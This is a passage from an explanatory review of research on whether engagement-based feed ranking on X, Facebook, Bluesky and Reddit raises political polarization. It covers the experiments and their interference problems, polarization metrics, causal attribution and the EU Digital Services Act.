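- opposition to working with the other party
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- biased treatment of politicized facts

Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 percent of the average feed before the researchers changed anything.

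In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, everyone kept their ordinary feed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down in one experiment (727 people) and added more of them in the other (529 people). Each total includes a control group. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees, in short surveys within the feed and again the day after the study.

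| Outcome, compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

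Seeing fewer hostile posts made people warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them colder. Effects in both directions make chance a less likely explanation, but neither estimate is precise. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the day after run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees with fewer hostile posts and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees with more. Participants are also unlikely to have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted, because 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience of X.

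Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of rising affective polarization in the United States, but the shift is only 2 degrees out of 100. The experiment also measured only people's warmth towards the other party, rather than the gap between that and their warmth towards their own party. If warmth towards their own party stayed the same, the gap also changed by 2 degrees.

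Nobody knows whether the effect lasted, as Beckwith says in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release about the *Science* version. The final survey came one day after the altered feed ended, and by then the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant.

It is also unclear whether a less hostile feed would hurt X's business. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 version of the study, no difference in time or likes was statistically significant.

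### How much of this is X's ranking?

The control groups saw X's usual ranking, so the difference of about 2 degrees is the experiment's estimate of the effect of that ranking compared with one that moves nearly all hostile posts down. To compare X's ranking with a chronological feed, we would also need to know how many hostile posts a chronological feed would have contained.

In an audit by Morosini and colleagues a few months after the summer of 2024, X's ranked feed contained 32 percent more polarizing posts than the chronological one. If the same was true of hostile posts that summer, a chronological feed would have contained roughly 8 per 100, and ranking would have added about 2.6.

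The two halves of the experiment suggest different effects for those 2.6 posts. Moving hostile posts down removed about 9.7 per 100 and made people 2.1 degrees warmer, so the proportional effect of 2.6 posts would be about 0.6 degrees. Adding about 2.4 hostile posts per 100 made people 2.5 degrees colder, so by that measure the effect would be about 2.6 degrees. Both estimates are rough, but they show that X's ranking could have a much smaller effect than the most effective change to it.

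The lower figure fits better with the experiment that switched ranking on and off on X, which found no change in partisanship or affective polarization, to within about 0.04 standard deviations. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an effect of 0.6 degrees would be about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for that experiment to detect. An effect of 2.6 degrees would be about 0.10, which it probably would have detected. The two experiments took place a year apart and used different measures, but their results are compatible. X's ranking may add only a little hostility to a platform that already has plenty, which would explain why removing nearly all of that hostility has a larger effect than turning the ranking off.

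### An engagement feed built for an experiment

Researchers can measure the chronological baseline directly if they run both feeds themselves, and Bluesky lets anyone build a feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One was chronological, one ranked posts by engagement, much as large platforms do, and one reduced the influence of extreme users, who post a disproportionate share of toxic content. No company could change the rankings partway through, as Meta had done in 2020.

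*'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that, compared with a chronological feed on Bluesky, an engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. A third, diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more.

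The experiment changed how hostile participants thought other people were. Neither account reports a change in how participants themselves felt about the other party. Someone can come to believe that Bluesky users despise Republicans without disliking Republicans any more than before, so this is not evidence that engagement ranking increased affective polarization.

The two reports also disagree about what the third feed did. Kellogg Insight says it only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies and made no decisions about content, which would mean that limiting a few dominant accounts was enough to make the feed less toxic. Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, in which case the researchers built part of the reduction in toxicity into the ranking. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results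 may not carry over to a platform where both parties are well represented.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether such changes affect people's own feelings over months rather than days. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group with the platforms' usual feeds. A competition among researchers produced three of the rankings, and the organizers chose the other two.

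The polarization index combines the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties with the gap in how comfortable they would be having friends from each.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
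| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news outlets | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

For the five rankings combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. They felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence.

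The evidence that the new rankings reduced polarization is moderate. The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which is encouraging. But the rankings shared one control group, so if that group happened to become slightly more polarized for other reasons, all five would appear to reduce polarization. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

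The design could also understate the effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers. Participants who scrolled mostly on their phones still saw mostly the usual ranking.

By the last survey, participants had used the new rankings for three to four months. This suggests that the effect doesn't necessarily wear off as people get used to a feed, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last if they returned to the old ranking. The new rankings also increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes, and participants rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse.

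### Sources or hostility?

The experiments on Facebook and X changed very different amounts of hostile content, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. This table's figures for X after the change are estimates from the reported percentages.

| Experiment | Hostile or uncivil posts per 100 | Time on the new feed | Feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, own side demoted | 3.2 → 2.8 | Three months | No measurable change |
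| Facebook, chronological feed | 3.2 → 1.8 | Three months | No measurable change |
| X, hostile posts moved down | 10.6 → 0.9 | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, hostile posts added | 10.6 → 13.0 | One week | 2.5 degrees colder |

When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, they changed whose posts people saw but left the level of incivility almost the same. Participants' feelings did not change, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, which is less than the combined effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. On X, moving hostile posts down or adding more of them did change feelings. These results suggest that the hostility of posts affects feelings more than the political mix of sources does.

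The amount of hostile content doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. On X, adding 2.4 hostile posts per 100 had a clear effect, while on Facebook, removing 1.4 uncivil posts per 100 had none. The studies also measured different kinds of content, since the X classifier could count a calmly worded post calling for the other party to be kept out of power as hostile even if it wasn't uncivil. Participants' feeds were about 32 percent political on X, compared with about 14 percent on Facebook. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whom Beckwith quotes, warn that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

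The X experiment didn't fully separate the effect of hostile posts from the effect of their sources either. The posts it added came from the user's own side, so those feeds became more one-sided as well as more hostile. The Facebook result makes it less likely that the sources caused the change in feelings, but only if the two platforms work alike.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of sources also matters. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news from politically varied outlets reduced polarization about as much as moving toxic posts down. Stray and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Ro'ee Levy (2021), in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarized, by about 1 degree. But Piccardi and colleagues cite an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) in which exposure to opposing views increased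 polarization. Perhaps reading credible news from the other side has a different effect from reading its partisans or hearing less from one's own friends.

Hostile posts are therefore a more likely cause of hostile feelings than posts from one's own side, but this comparison relies on experiments with different platforms, users and measures. A single experiment could vary both. One group would keep the usual ranking, a second would see fewer posts from its own side but just as many hostile ones, a third would see fewer hostile posts from the same mix of sources, and a fourth would get both changes. Comparing the fourth group with the third would show whether hearing more from opponents improves people's feelings towards them once most hostile posts are gone.

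## What do experiments on individual users miss?

Participants in a feed experiment share the platform with each other and with millions of people whose feeds stay the same. A company that changed its ranking for everyone would also change what people post, which accounts do well and what the ranking model learns. A comparison between the experiment's groups misses these changes if they affect both groups equally or are too small to appear during the experiment.

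### When calmer posts reach the control group

Interference means that one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. Suppose a platform tests a ranking that demotes insults, and hostility towards the other party starts at 40 points. Having the new feed lowers a user's hostility by 2 points. People who see fewer insults also write fewer, so a user whose contacts all have the new feed becomes another 4 points less hostile:

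hostility = 40 − 2 × (1 with the new feed, 0 without) − 4 × (share of contacts with the new feed)

| Who gets the new feed | Hostility with the new feed | Hostility with the old feed | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny random sample | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| A random half of users | 36 | 38 | 2 |
| Everyone | 34 | – | – |

Changing the feed for everyone lowers hostility by 6 points, from 40 to 34, but the experiment on half the users and the one on a tiny sample both measure a drop of 2. When half the users get the new feed, their calmer posts also reach the control group, so hostility falls in both groups and the difference between them leaves out the drop they share. In the tiny sample, the control group stays at 40, but almost none of the participants' contacts have the new feed, so the other 4 points of the drop don't occur. Most of the experiments on Facebook and X resemble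 the one on a tiny sample, since their participants were a very small share of all users.

Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them than they did in the experiment. Participants had months to adapt to the new rankings, but the people they followed experienced no change that they could adapt to.

### What creators learn to post

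Creators, the people and organizations that post for an audience, may also adapt to a ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which posts that suit the ranking reach more people, creators learn what works, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this could pose serious risks even if a ranked feed does little to persuade its readers in the short term. A chronological feed would not protect users from this change, because it draws on the same supply.

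An experiment on a few thousand users gives creators no reason to adapt. Suppose a newspaper gets 120,000 views with an outraged headline and 100,000 with a calm one, and a new ranking halves the views of outraged headlines. If 1 reader in 10,000 has the new ranking, the outraged headline loses 6 views and remains the better choice. If every reader has it, the outraged headline gets 60,000 views, and the newspaper has a reason to switch to the calm one.

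Clementson's article is a commentary, so the evidence for adaptation must come from elsewhere. The best-known case is Facebook's January 2018 change to its News Feed, which gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had complained to Facebook about the results. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of that reporting, Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content". Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India also told Facebook that the change had "forced them to skew negative".

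These people knew what they were posting and why, but they also had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, and a party that runs a negative campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the Journal's report that Facebook's own researchers had found publishers and parties shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. This is better evidence, but the summary omits the size of the shift and how the researchers separated it from other political changes.

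Experiments show more clearly that feedback affects how much people post. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes tests on LinkedIn of a ranking designed to distribute feedback so that creators would post more. The ranking succeeded, and hundreds of thousands of creators benefited. The Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues also found that people who received more feedback wrote more posts.

The evidence that people post with more hostility is weaker than the evidence that they post more. Narayanan writes in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. Uncivil posts would presumably get some of that attention in a chronological feed too, since people also reply to insults there.

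Two theoretical papers describe how creators' adaptation to an algorithm could change what gets posted. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) treats creators as players competing for a limited pool of attention. It defines the content an algorithm encourages as what creators produce at equilibrium, when none of them would gain by posting something else. In this model, a system that experiments more with its recommendations encourages broadly appealing content, while one that experiments less encourages creators to specialize. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows that the way a platform allocates attention can make whole categories of niche content disappear. An experiment that varies viewers' feeds couldn't detect the effect of losing creators who had already left.

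These responses could take years, far longer than the experiments on individual users lasted. A party might choose different candidates after learning which ones do well online, and people who never use the platform would then see those candidates on television.

### Two groups, one model

Another problem with large tests run by platforms is that both groups' behaviour usually trains the same model. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. Suppose a new ranking shows unfamiliar posts to half the users. The shared model learns which of these posts people like and starts recommending them to the other half as well.

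This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a new ranking tries out unfamiliar posts on users, and because some are dull, users spend 1 minute less a day on the platform. Training the model on users' data adds 2 minutes a day if everyone has the old ranking and 5 if everyone has the new one. Switching everyone to the new ranking would therefore add 2 minutes (−1 + 5 − 2). In a test on half the users, both groups gain 3.5 minutes from the pooled data, so the only difference between them is the lost minute. The company would reject a ranking that would have increased use. A test of a ranking's effect on hostility could mislead in the same way.

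Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items under different pairs of algorithms. In the worst cases, sharing data between the two algorithms made one's recommendations seem nearly ten times as popular as they would have been if everyone had used it. Studies that use browser extensions should mostly avoid this bias, because a few thousand people hardly affect a model trained on a whole platform.

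One remedy is to train a separate model on each group's data. But each model then has less data to learn from, which may harm one model more than the other, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that separating the data this way is often infeasible. Another remedy is to split the posts as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own half. Splitting the posts by author would also keep calmer posts from reaching the control group, but friends in different groups would no longer see each other's posts in their feeds.

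### Letting the feedback loop run

Researchers can also build a miniature platform and change the ranking for everyone on it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues did this in a simulation and then with people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Users arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of ten news articles about the same event and click on one, which they can then highlight (like or share). Every user and article has one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right.

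The list puts the most popular articles first. Each click adds to an article's popularity within each of three groups of users (left, centre and right):

gain in popularity = (1 + η if the user highlights the article, otherwise 1) × (1 for the user's own group, 1 − λ for the others)

Here η is the reward for highlights and λ is the degree of personalization. If λ is 0, everyone sees the same list, and if it is 1, each group's list depends only on that group's behaviour.

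The mechanism depends on three habits, which D'Ignazi and colleagues measured in 432 Americans. People clicked more on articles near the top, and each place got about 9 percent more clicks than the one below it. They preferred articles that matched their own position. People with extreme positions highlighted about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

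If a highlight counts 100 times as much as a click (η = 100), an article with 10 clicks and 5 highlights gains 510 points, while one with 12 clicks and 4 highlights gains 412, although the second would win on clicks alone. Articles that extreme users like therefore rise to the top, where less extreme users on the same side are more likely to click on them.

In the main experiment, 1,534 people used 24 separate lists, each of which changed in response to about 250 visits. Half the lists had no personalization or reward for highlights, and the other half had full personalization and a reward of 100. Left- and right-leaning users clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often with the second kind of list. Extreme-right articles moved from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2 in the lists shown to right-leaning users.

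Each list adapted only to its own visitors, so the two conditions did not share data. But each combination of topic and condition had only three lists, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. The results were significant when the researchers grouped clicks into smaller blocks.

The experiment shows that real people's clicks can produce this feedback loop, at least under strong settings. It doesn't show how large the effect is on Facebook or X, which use many more signals. Participants had to click on something, every article carried a political label, and one highlight counted for as much as 100 extra clicks. The set of articles was fixed, so publishers couldn't adapt. The experiment measured polarization as the gap between the articles that left- and right-leaning users clicked on, and didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

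*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) also simulates opinions, but with language models in place of people. The network has 100 agents with opinions between −1 and +1. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post about remote work and its contacts read it. The language model receives the post and each reader's current opinion and stubbornness, and returns the reader's new opinion. The recommender either adds 200 ties before the simulation starts or shows each post to four extra agents. It favours agents with contacts in common and, in some versions, similar opinions.

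Over ten runs, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. But agents also read more posts with recommendations. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared runs after the same number of post views, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08, so some of the effect came from agents reading more, regardless of what the posts contained.

The result also depends on how language models react to disagreement. In a separate test, agents that read a post from the opposing side moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model. Takács and colleagues found little evidence of such a reaction in experiments with people, so the simulated network may polarize for a reason that applies to few real users. The agents also have no memory, accept every suggested connection and gain nothing from being popular. The simulation's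 figures are therefore not estimates for a real platform.

### Changing the feed for whole communities

Researchers can measure wider effects on a real platform by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed. In the first example, suppose 90 percent of each user's contacts are in the user's own cluster, and half the clusters get the new ranking. Hostility would average 34.2 in those clusters and 39.8 in the others, a difference of 5.6, which is close to the full effect of 6.

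This design assumes that few contacts cross between clusters. It also needs many clusters, because connected people provide less independent information. Randomizing clusters of friends would still miss how a national newspaper responds, because it has readers in both groups and publishes the same articles for all of them.

Countries are better clusters for this purpose because most have their own parties and news outlets. Brennan and colleagues analysed a real test that assigned whole countries to a ranking promoting recently published content. Among countries that kept the old ranking, those whose users shared more interests with the treated countries also watched or read more new content during the test. This suggests that the new ranking affected them through the shared model. The researchers caution that this before-and-after analysis is not rigorous causal evidence. The test measured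 engagement rather than political attitudes.

A platform could also launch a ranking in some countries first and in others later:

effect = change in polarization in early countries − change over the same period in later countries

If polarization rises by 3 points in the early countries and by 1 point in countries still waiting for the launch, the estimated effect is 2 points. This assumes that polarization would have changed equally in both groups without the launch, and that the launch did not affect the countries still waiting. The first assumption fails if the company starts with countries where an election is approaching. Randomizing the order would help, though with only a few countries, one bitter election could still distort the result. Brennan and colleagues analysed a single-wave version of this design.

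Platforms can also alternate all their users between two rankings, which is called a switchback design. This avoids having two groups at the same time, but effects can carry over from one period to the next. Someone who becomes hostile in the first week may still be hostile in the second, so the method is better for measuring clicks than political attitudes.

Researchers outside the platforms usually have to rely on changes whose dates are known. The launch of "People You May Know" was easy to study because friendships jumped within days. Attitudes change more slowly, so researchers need a comparison group to study them.

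Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) used this approach in *Ranking for engagement* to study Facebook's January 2018 change. In Italian polls from June 2017 to June 2018, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. In American surveys from 2016 to 2019, they compared Facebook users with users of other social media.

| Outcome | Average before the change | Estimated effect |
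|---|---|---|
| Italians who place themselves outside the moderate range | 36% | +4.6 percentage points |
| Affective polarization in Italy | 1.21 | +0.07 (about 0.12 standard deviations) |
| Americans who call themselves very liberal or very conservative | 19% | +7.2 percentage points |

The paper's text gives the effect on affective polarization as 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in its table imply about 0.12. In Italy, the effect on political position became significant only from the third month, which would fit a gradual change in what people read and post.

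These are the most direct estimates of how a change to a whole platform affected political attitudes, but they depend on strong assumptions. Italy held a general election in March 2018, and people who followed politics online may have reacted to it differently from other people. The estimates were larger when Germano and colleagues left out January to March, but the election's effects could have lasted past March. The Italian polls also had no question about Facebook, so the researchers used internet use as a stand-in for Facebook use. In the United States, the kinds of people who used Facebook could have changed over three years.

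Interference is a problem here too. If Facebook's change made Italian politicians more aggressive, people who got their news from television would have seen that as well. Comparing the two groups would miss this shared effect and could underestimate the total effect.

It is also often unclear when a change took place. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that platforms often introduce changes gradually, and usually around major events such as elections. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports, for example, that in the first half of 2019, shares of posts by local Republican parties in the United States doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more often. The shift began towards the end of 2018, months after Facebook had announced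 its new ranking, and the researchers said the cause was difficult to know.

### Could the wider effects be smaller or reversed?

A sceptic could accept that individual experiments miss these effects and still doubt that the effects make feeds more harmful. Creators may find ways around a new ranking. In a small experiment, nobody has a reason to disguise insults from a classifier, but many authors would have one if a platform demoted insults for everyone. Suppose removing insults lowers hostility by 2 points in the experiment, but authors disguise three quarters of their insults after the full launch. If the effect is proportional to the insults removed, it falls to 0.5 points.

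Some people may also move to another platform if the new feed bores them. Hostility on the first platform would then fall even if nobody had become less hostile, and an audit of that platform alone would overstate the benefit.

The effect could even change direction. Suppose an experiment gives a small group of users a ranking with more posts by their political opponents, and reading these posts lowers the users' hostility by 2 points. If everyone gets this ranking, opponents also see more of these users' posts and start replying to them. If angry replies raise hostility by 3 points, the ranking would cause a net increase of 1 point across the platform.

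The models don't show whether feed ranking raises or lowers polarization either. In the simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarization than moderate numbers, perhaps because agents encountered more opponents. The ranking in D'Ignazi and colleagues' model promotes extreme articles because extreme users like and share more. If centrists liked and shared the most, the same formula would promote centrist articles.

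There is some reason to suspect that engagement ranking has harmful effects beyond those found in experiments on individual users, especially by changing what publishers and politicians post. But most of the evidence on the tone of those posts is testimony, and the estimates for Facebook's 2018 change could partly reflect other events. A null result among individual users doesn't rule out an effect on the population, but it isn't evidence of one either. A platform could test for such an effect by launching a new ranking in randomly chosen countries, counting hostile posts by the same politicians and outlets before and after, and surveying both users and non-users.

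## Can a polarization score ever show that a ranking model did harm?

A polarization score describes how divided a population is at one time. If the score is 60 on a platform with a ranked feed, it might have been 50, 60 or 70 with a different feed, so the score alone attributes nothing to the ranking. It can still help to show harm if it serves as the outcome in a comparison between feeds. The comparison has to meet four conditions:

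- It names the baseline feed.
- It has a credible source of variation in ranking, meaning that something other than users' own behaviour affected which ranking they got.
- The score doesn't change merely because the feed affects who speaks.
- The researchers state why a change in the score would be harmful.

### From a score to a harm

Random assignment is the most reliable source of variation, but researchers can't always decide which feed people use. Where a platform lets users choose, researchers can randomly invite some of them to switch. Suppose 30 percent of invited users switch to a chronological feed, compared with 10 percent of the others, and the invited group ends up 0.4 points less polarized on average. The invitation changed the feed of only 20 percent of the group, so

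effect of switching = 0.4 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 2 points

This estimate applies to people who would switch only if invited. It assumes that the invitation affects attitudes only by getting people to switch. An invitation that warned users about divisive feeds would break that assumption.

Even a randomized experiment can give a misleading polarization score if the feed affects who posts. Suppose researchers measure polarization as the variance of the opinions in users' posts. Of 1,000 users, 100 hold opinion −1, 800 hold 0 and 100 hold +1. With a chronological feed, a fifth of each group posts, and the variance is 0.20, the same as among all users. With a ranked feed that rewards strong statements, half of the users at each extreme post, but only a tenth of the moderates do. Nobody has changed their mind, but the variance rises to 0.56.

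The feed did cause that rise, but by changing who spoke rather than what people thought. Moderates abandoning a debate may be a harm in itself, and an auditor could report it as one, but it isn't evidence that the population's opinions have moved apart.

Surveying users avoids this problem only if the researchers survey everyone they assigned to a feed. If moderates quit because of the ranked feed and the survey reaches only those who stayed, the results are distorted in the same way. Inferring people's politics from the accounts they follow has a similar weakness, because a ranked feed can prompt new follows without changing anyone's mind.

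We also need a reason to count a change in a score as harm. Suppose most residents of the town with the disputed main street rate the plan at 5 because they have barely heard of it. They learn about it through a lively debate, and the cyclists' and shopkeepers' ratings move apart. Opinion polarization has risen, but it would be odd to call this harm, because people have worked out what they want.

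Researchers should also decide in advance how large a change would matter, because with enough users even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Averages can hide how the change is distributed. If users become half a degree colder towards the other party on average, everyone could be slightly colder, or 1 person in 100 could be 50 degrees colder and the rest unchanged.

### Which score to use

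Any of the usual polarization scores can be the outcome measure in a randomized experiment that compares a ranking model with a specified baseline. The scores differ in how easily the feed distorts them and in how strongly they support a claim of harm.

| Score | How to limit distortion by who speaks | Why a rise might be harmful | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion spread | Survey everyone assigned, including people who never post | Compromise becomes harder | People may have learned about an issue |
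| Affective thermometers | Do the same, and record each person's party before the experiment | People may refuse to deal with opponents | The other party may have behaved badly |
| Network segregation | Include silent users' follows, though replies by definition leave these users out | People may hear fewer opposing arguments | People may be avoiding abuse |

Very different populations can get the same score on a measure of opinion spread. On a scale from 0 to 10, the variance is 4 in a town where half the residents answer 3 and half answer 7. It is also 4 in a town where 84 percent answer 5 and the rest split evenly between 0 and 10. The first town has two camps, while the second has a large centre and a few people at the extremes. Researchers therefore need to report the whole distribution as well as the variance.

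Several of the feed experiments used affective thermometers, on which people rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100 degrees. If someone gives their own party 75 and the other party 25, the gap is 50. It falls to 45 if they warm to the other party by 5 degrees, but also if they become disillusioned with their own and rate it 5 degrees lower.

People can also drop out of this calculation by leaving their party. Suppose 80 partisans have a gap of 60 and 20 have a gap of 10, for an average of 50. If the ranked feed leads the lukewarm 20 to call themselves independents, the average of the remaining partisans rises to 60, although nobody's feelings have changed. Researchers can prevent this by recording party membership before the experiment and keeping everyone in the analysis.

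In countries with several parties, researchers must also decide how to measure the gap. If a voter rates their own party at 80 and three others at 60, 50 and 10, the gap is 40 against the average of the others and 70 against the most disliked. A feed that stirs up hostility towards one party would affect the second figure more.

Network segregation is the weakest evidence of harm. People may reply to different accounts simply because they see different posts. Some segregation scores, such as the coherence score used for the Brazilian tweets, also change when people's opinions change.

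Scores can also have misleading names. In their simulation of recommendation systems, Zhao and colleagues calculated a "subjective polarization index", which measures how alike the opinions of connected agents are. It peaks when all of an agent's contacts share its opinion, so a population that agreed about everything would get the highest possible score. They stress that network segregation, population-wide polarization and this index are not equivalent.

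If the suspected harm is hostility, feeling thermometers come closest to measuring it, but they don't establish harm on their own because colder feelings don't always lead to worse behaviour. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings slightly reduced affective polarization without significantly changing support for partisan violence. Thermometers can also miss changes in opinion. X's ranking moved policy attitudes but not affective polarization, so an auditor needs to measure both feelings and opinions. Segregation is most useful for explaining how a feed had an effect, once the other measures have shown that it had one.

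### When shares of blame don't exist

Even a perfect score and a perfect experiment may not show what share of polarization is the platform's fault. Suppose a polarization score would take these values:

| | Without ranking | With ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Without homophily | 10 | 12 |
| With homophily | 14 | 24 |

Homophily and ranking reinforce each other here, much as lopsided clicks and a click-based ranking did in Pariser's example.

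Together, the two causes add 14 points. If we count ranking first, it adds 2 points, from 10 to 12, and homophily adds the other 12. If we count homophily first, it adds 4 points and ranking adds 10. Ranking's share of the increase is therefore 14 percent or 71 percent, depending on the order. The two operate at the same time in the population, so we have no reason to prefer either order.

Averaging the two orders gives 6 points to ranking and 8 to homophily. Economists call this method the Shapley value. It treats the causes symmetrically, and its shares add up to the total, but it is a convention. Of the 14 points, ranking alone would produce 2 and homophily alone would produce 4. The other 8 arise only when both are present, and averaging splits them in half.

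The result also depends on how we list the causes. Suppose we divide homophily into users' choice of friends and their choice of what to click, and the 8 joint points arise only when both are combined with ranking. Averaging over every possible order then gives each of the three causes a third of the 8 points, so ranking's share drops from 6 points to about 4.7, even though neither the platform nor its users have changed.

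Assigning each cause a share of the polarization would make sense if their effects simply added up. If the score with both causes were 16, ranking would add 2 points and homophily 4, whichever was introduced first. But the effects are unlikely to add up in feeds that learn from users' behaviour.

We can still ask what these users' score would have been with another feed. They do have homophily, so without ranking their score would have been 14 instead of 24, and the effect of ranking is 10 points. We don't need to decide which cause to add first, because only the feed changes.

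If users lost their homophily but kept the ranked feed, the score would fall by 12 points, so it doesn't follow that they are responsible for only the remaining 4. This drop and the drop from removing the ranking add up to more than 14 because either change would remove the 8 joint points.

The 10-point effect is also specific to this population. Among users without homophily, the same ranking would add only 2 points. An audit in one country may therefore give a poor estimate for another, even if the platform uses the same model in both.

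How much changing a ranking would reduce polarization depends on the users the company actually has. The company could argue that its ranking would have done little damage if those users had been more open-minded, which may matter for moral blame but doesn't change the effect on them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Regulators in the European Union face these problems under the Digital Services Act, which places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the final text from the Council of the EU, these platforms have several duties that affect ranked feeds:

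- They must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks (Article 34).
- They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify (Article 35).
- They must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance (Article 37).
- They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38), which roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.
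- They must give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU (Article 40).

Article 34 does not list polarization among the risks. The closest item is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) repeat this wording in their advice on reducing risks to elections. Rising hostility between voters could plausibly count as a negative effect on civic discourse, but a rise in a polarization score doesn't qualify without an explanation of why the change is harmful.

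Auditors already have a baseline in the feed without profiling, but the Act doesn't specify how that feed must order posts. A platform could show the newest posts first or the most popular ones, and these orderings may differ in how much they polarize people. Auditors would also need to invite randomly chosen users to switch, since users who choose this feed themselves probably differ from those who keep the default.

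The independent audits assess whether a platform complied with its obligations, unlike the experiments and feed recordings that researchers call audits. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A positive opinion therefore does not show that the feed leaves users no more polarized than a baseline would.

Researchers who want data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data they request, protect it and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

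Article 40 could give outsiders the exposure logs that most studies have lacked, but it does not oblige platforms to run new experiments. Researchers who receive only logs of ordinary use would still face confounding.

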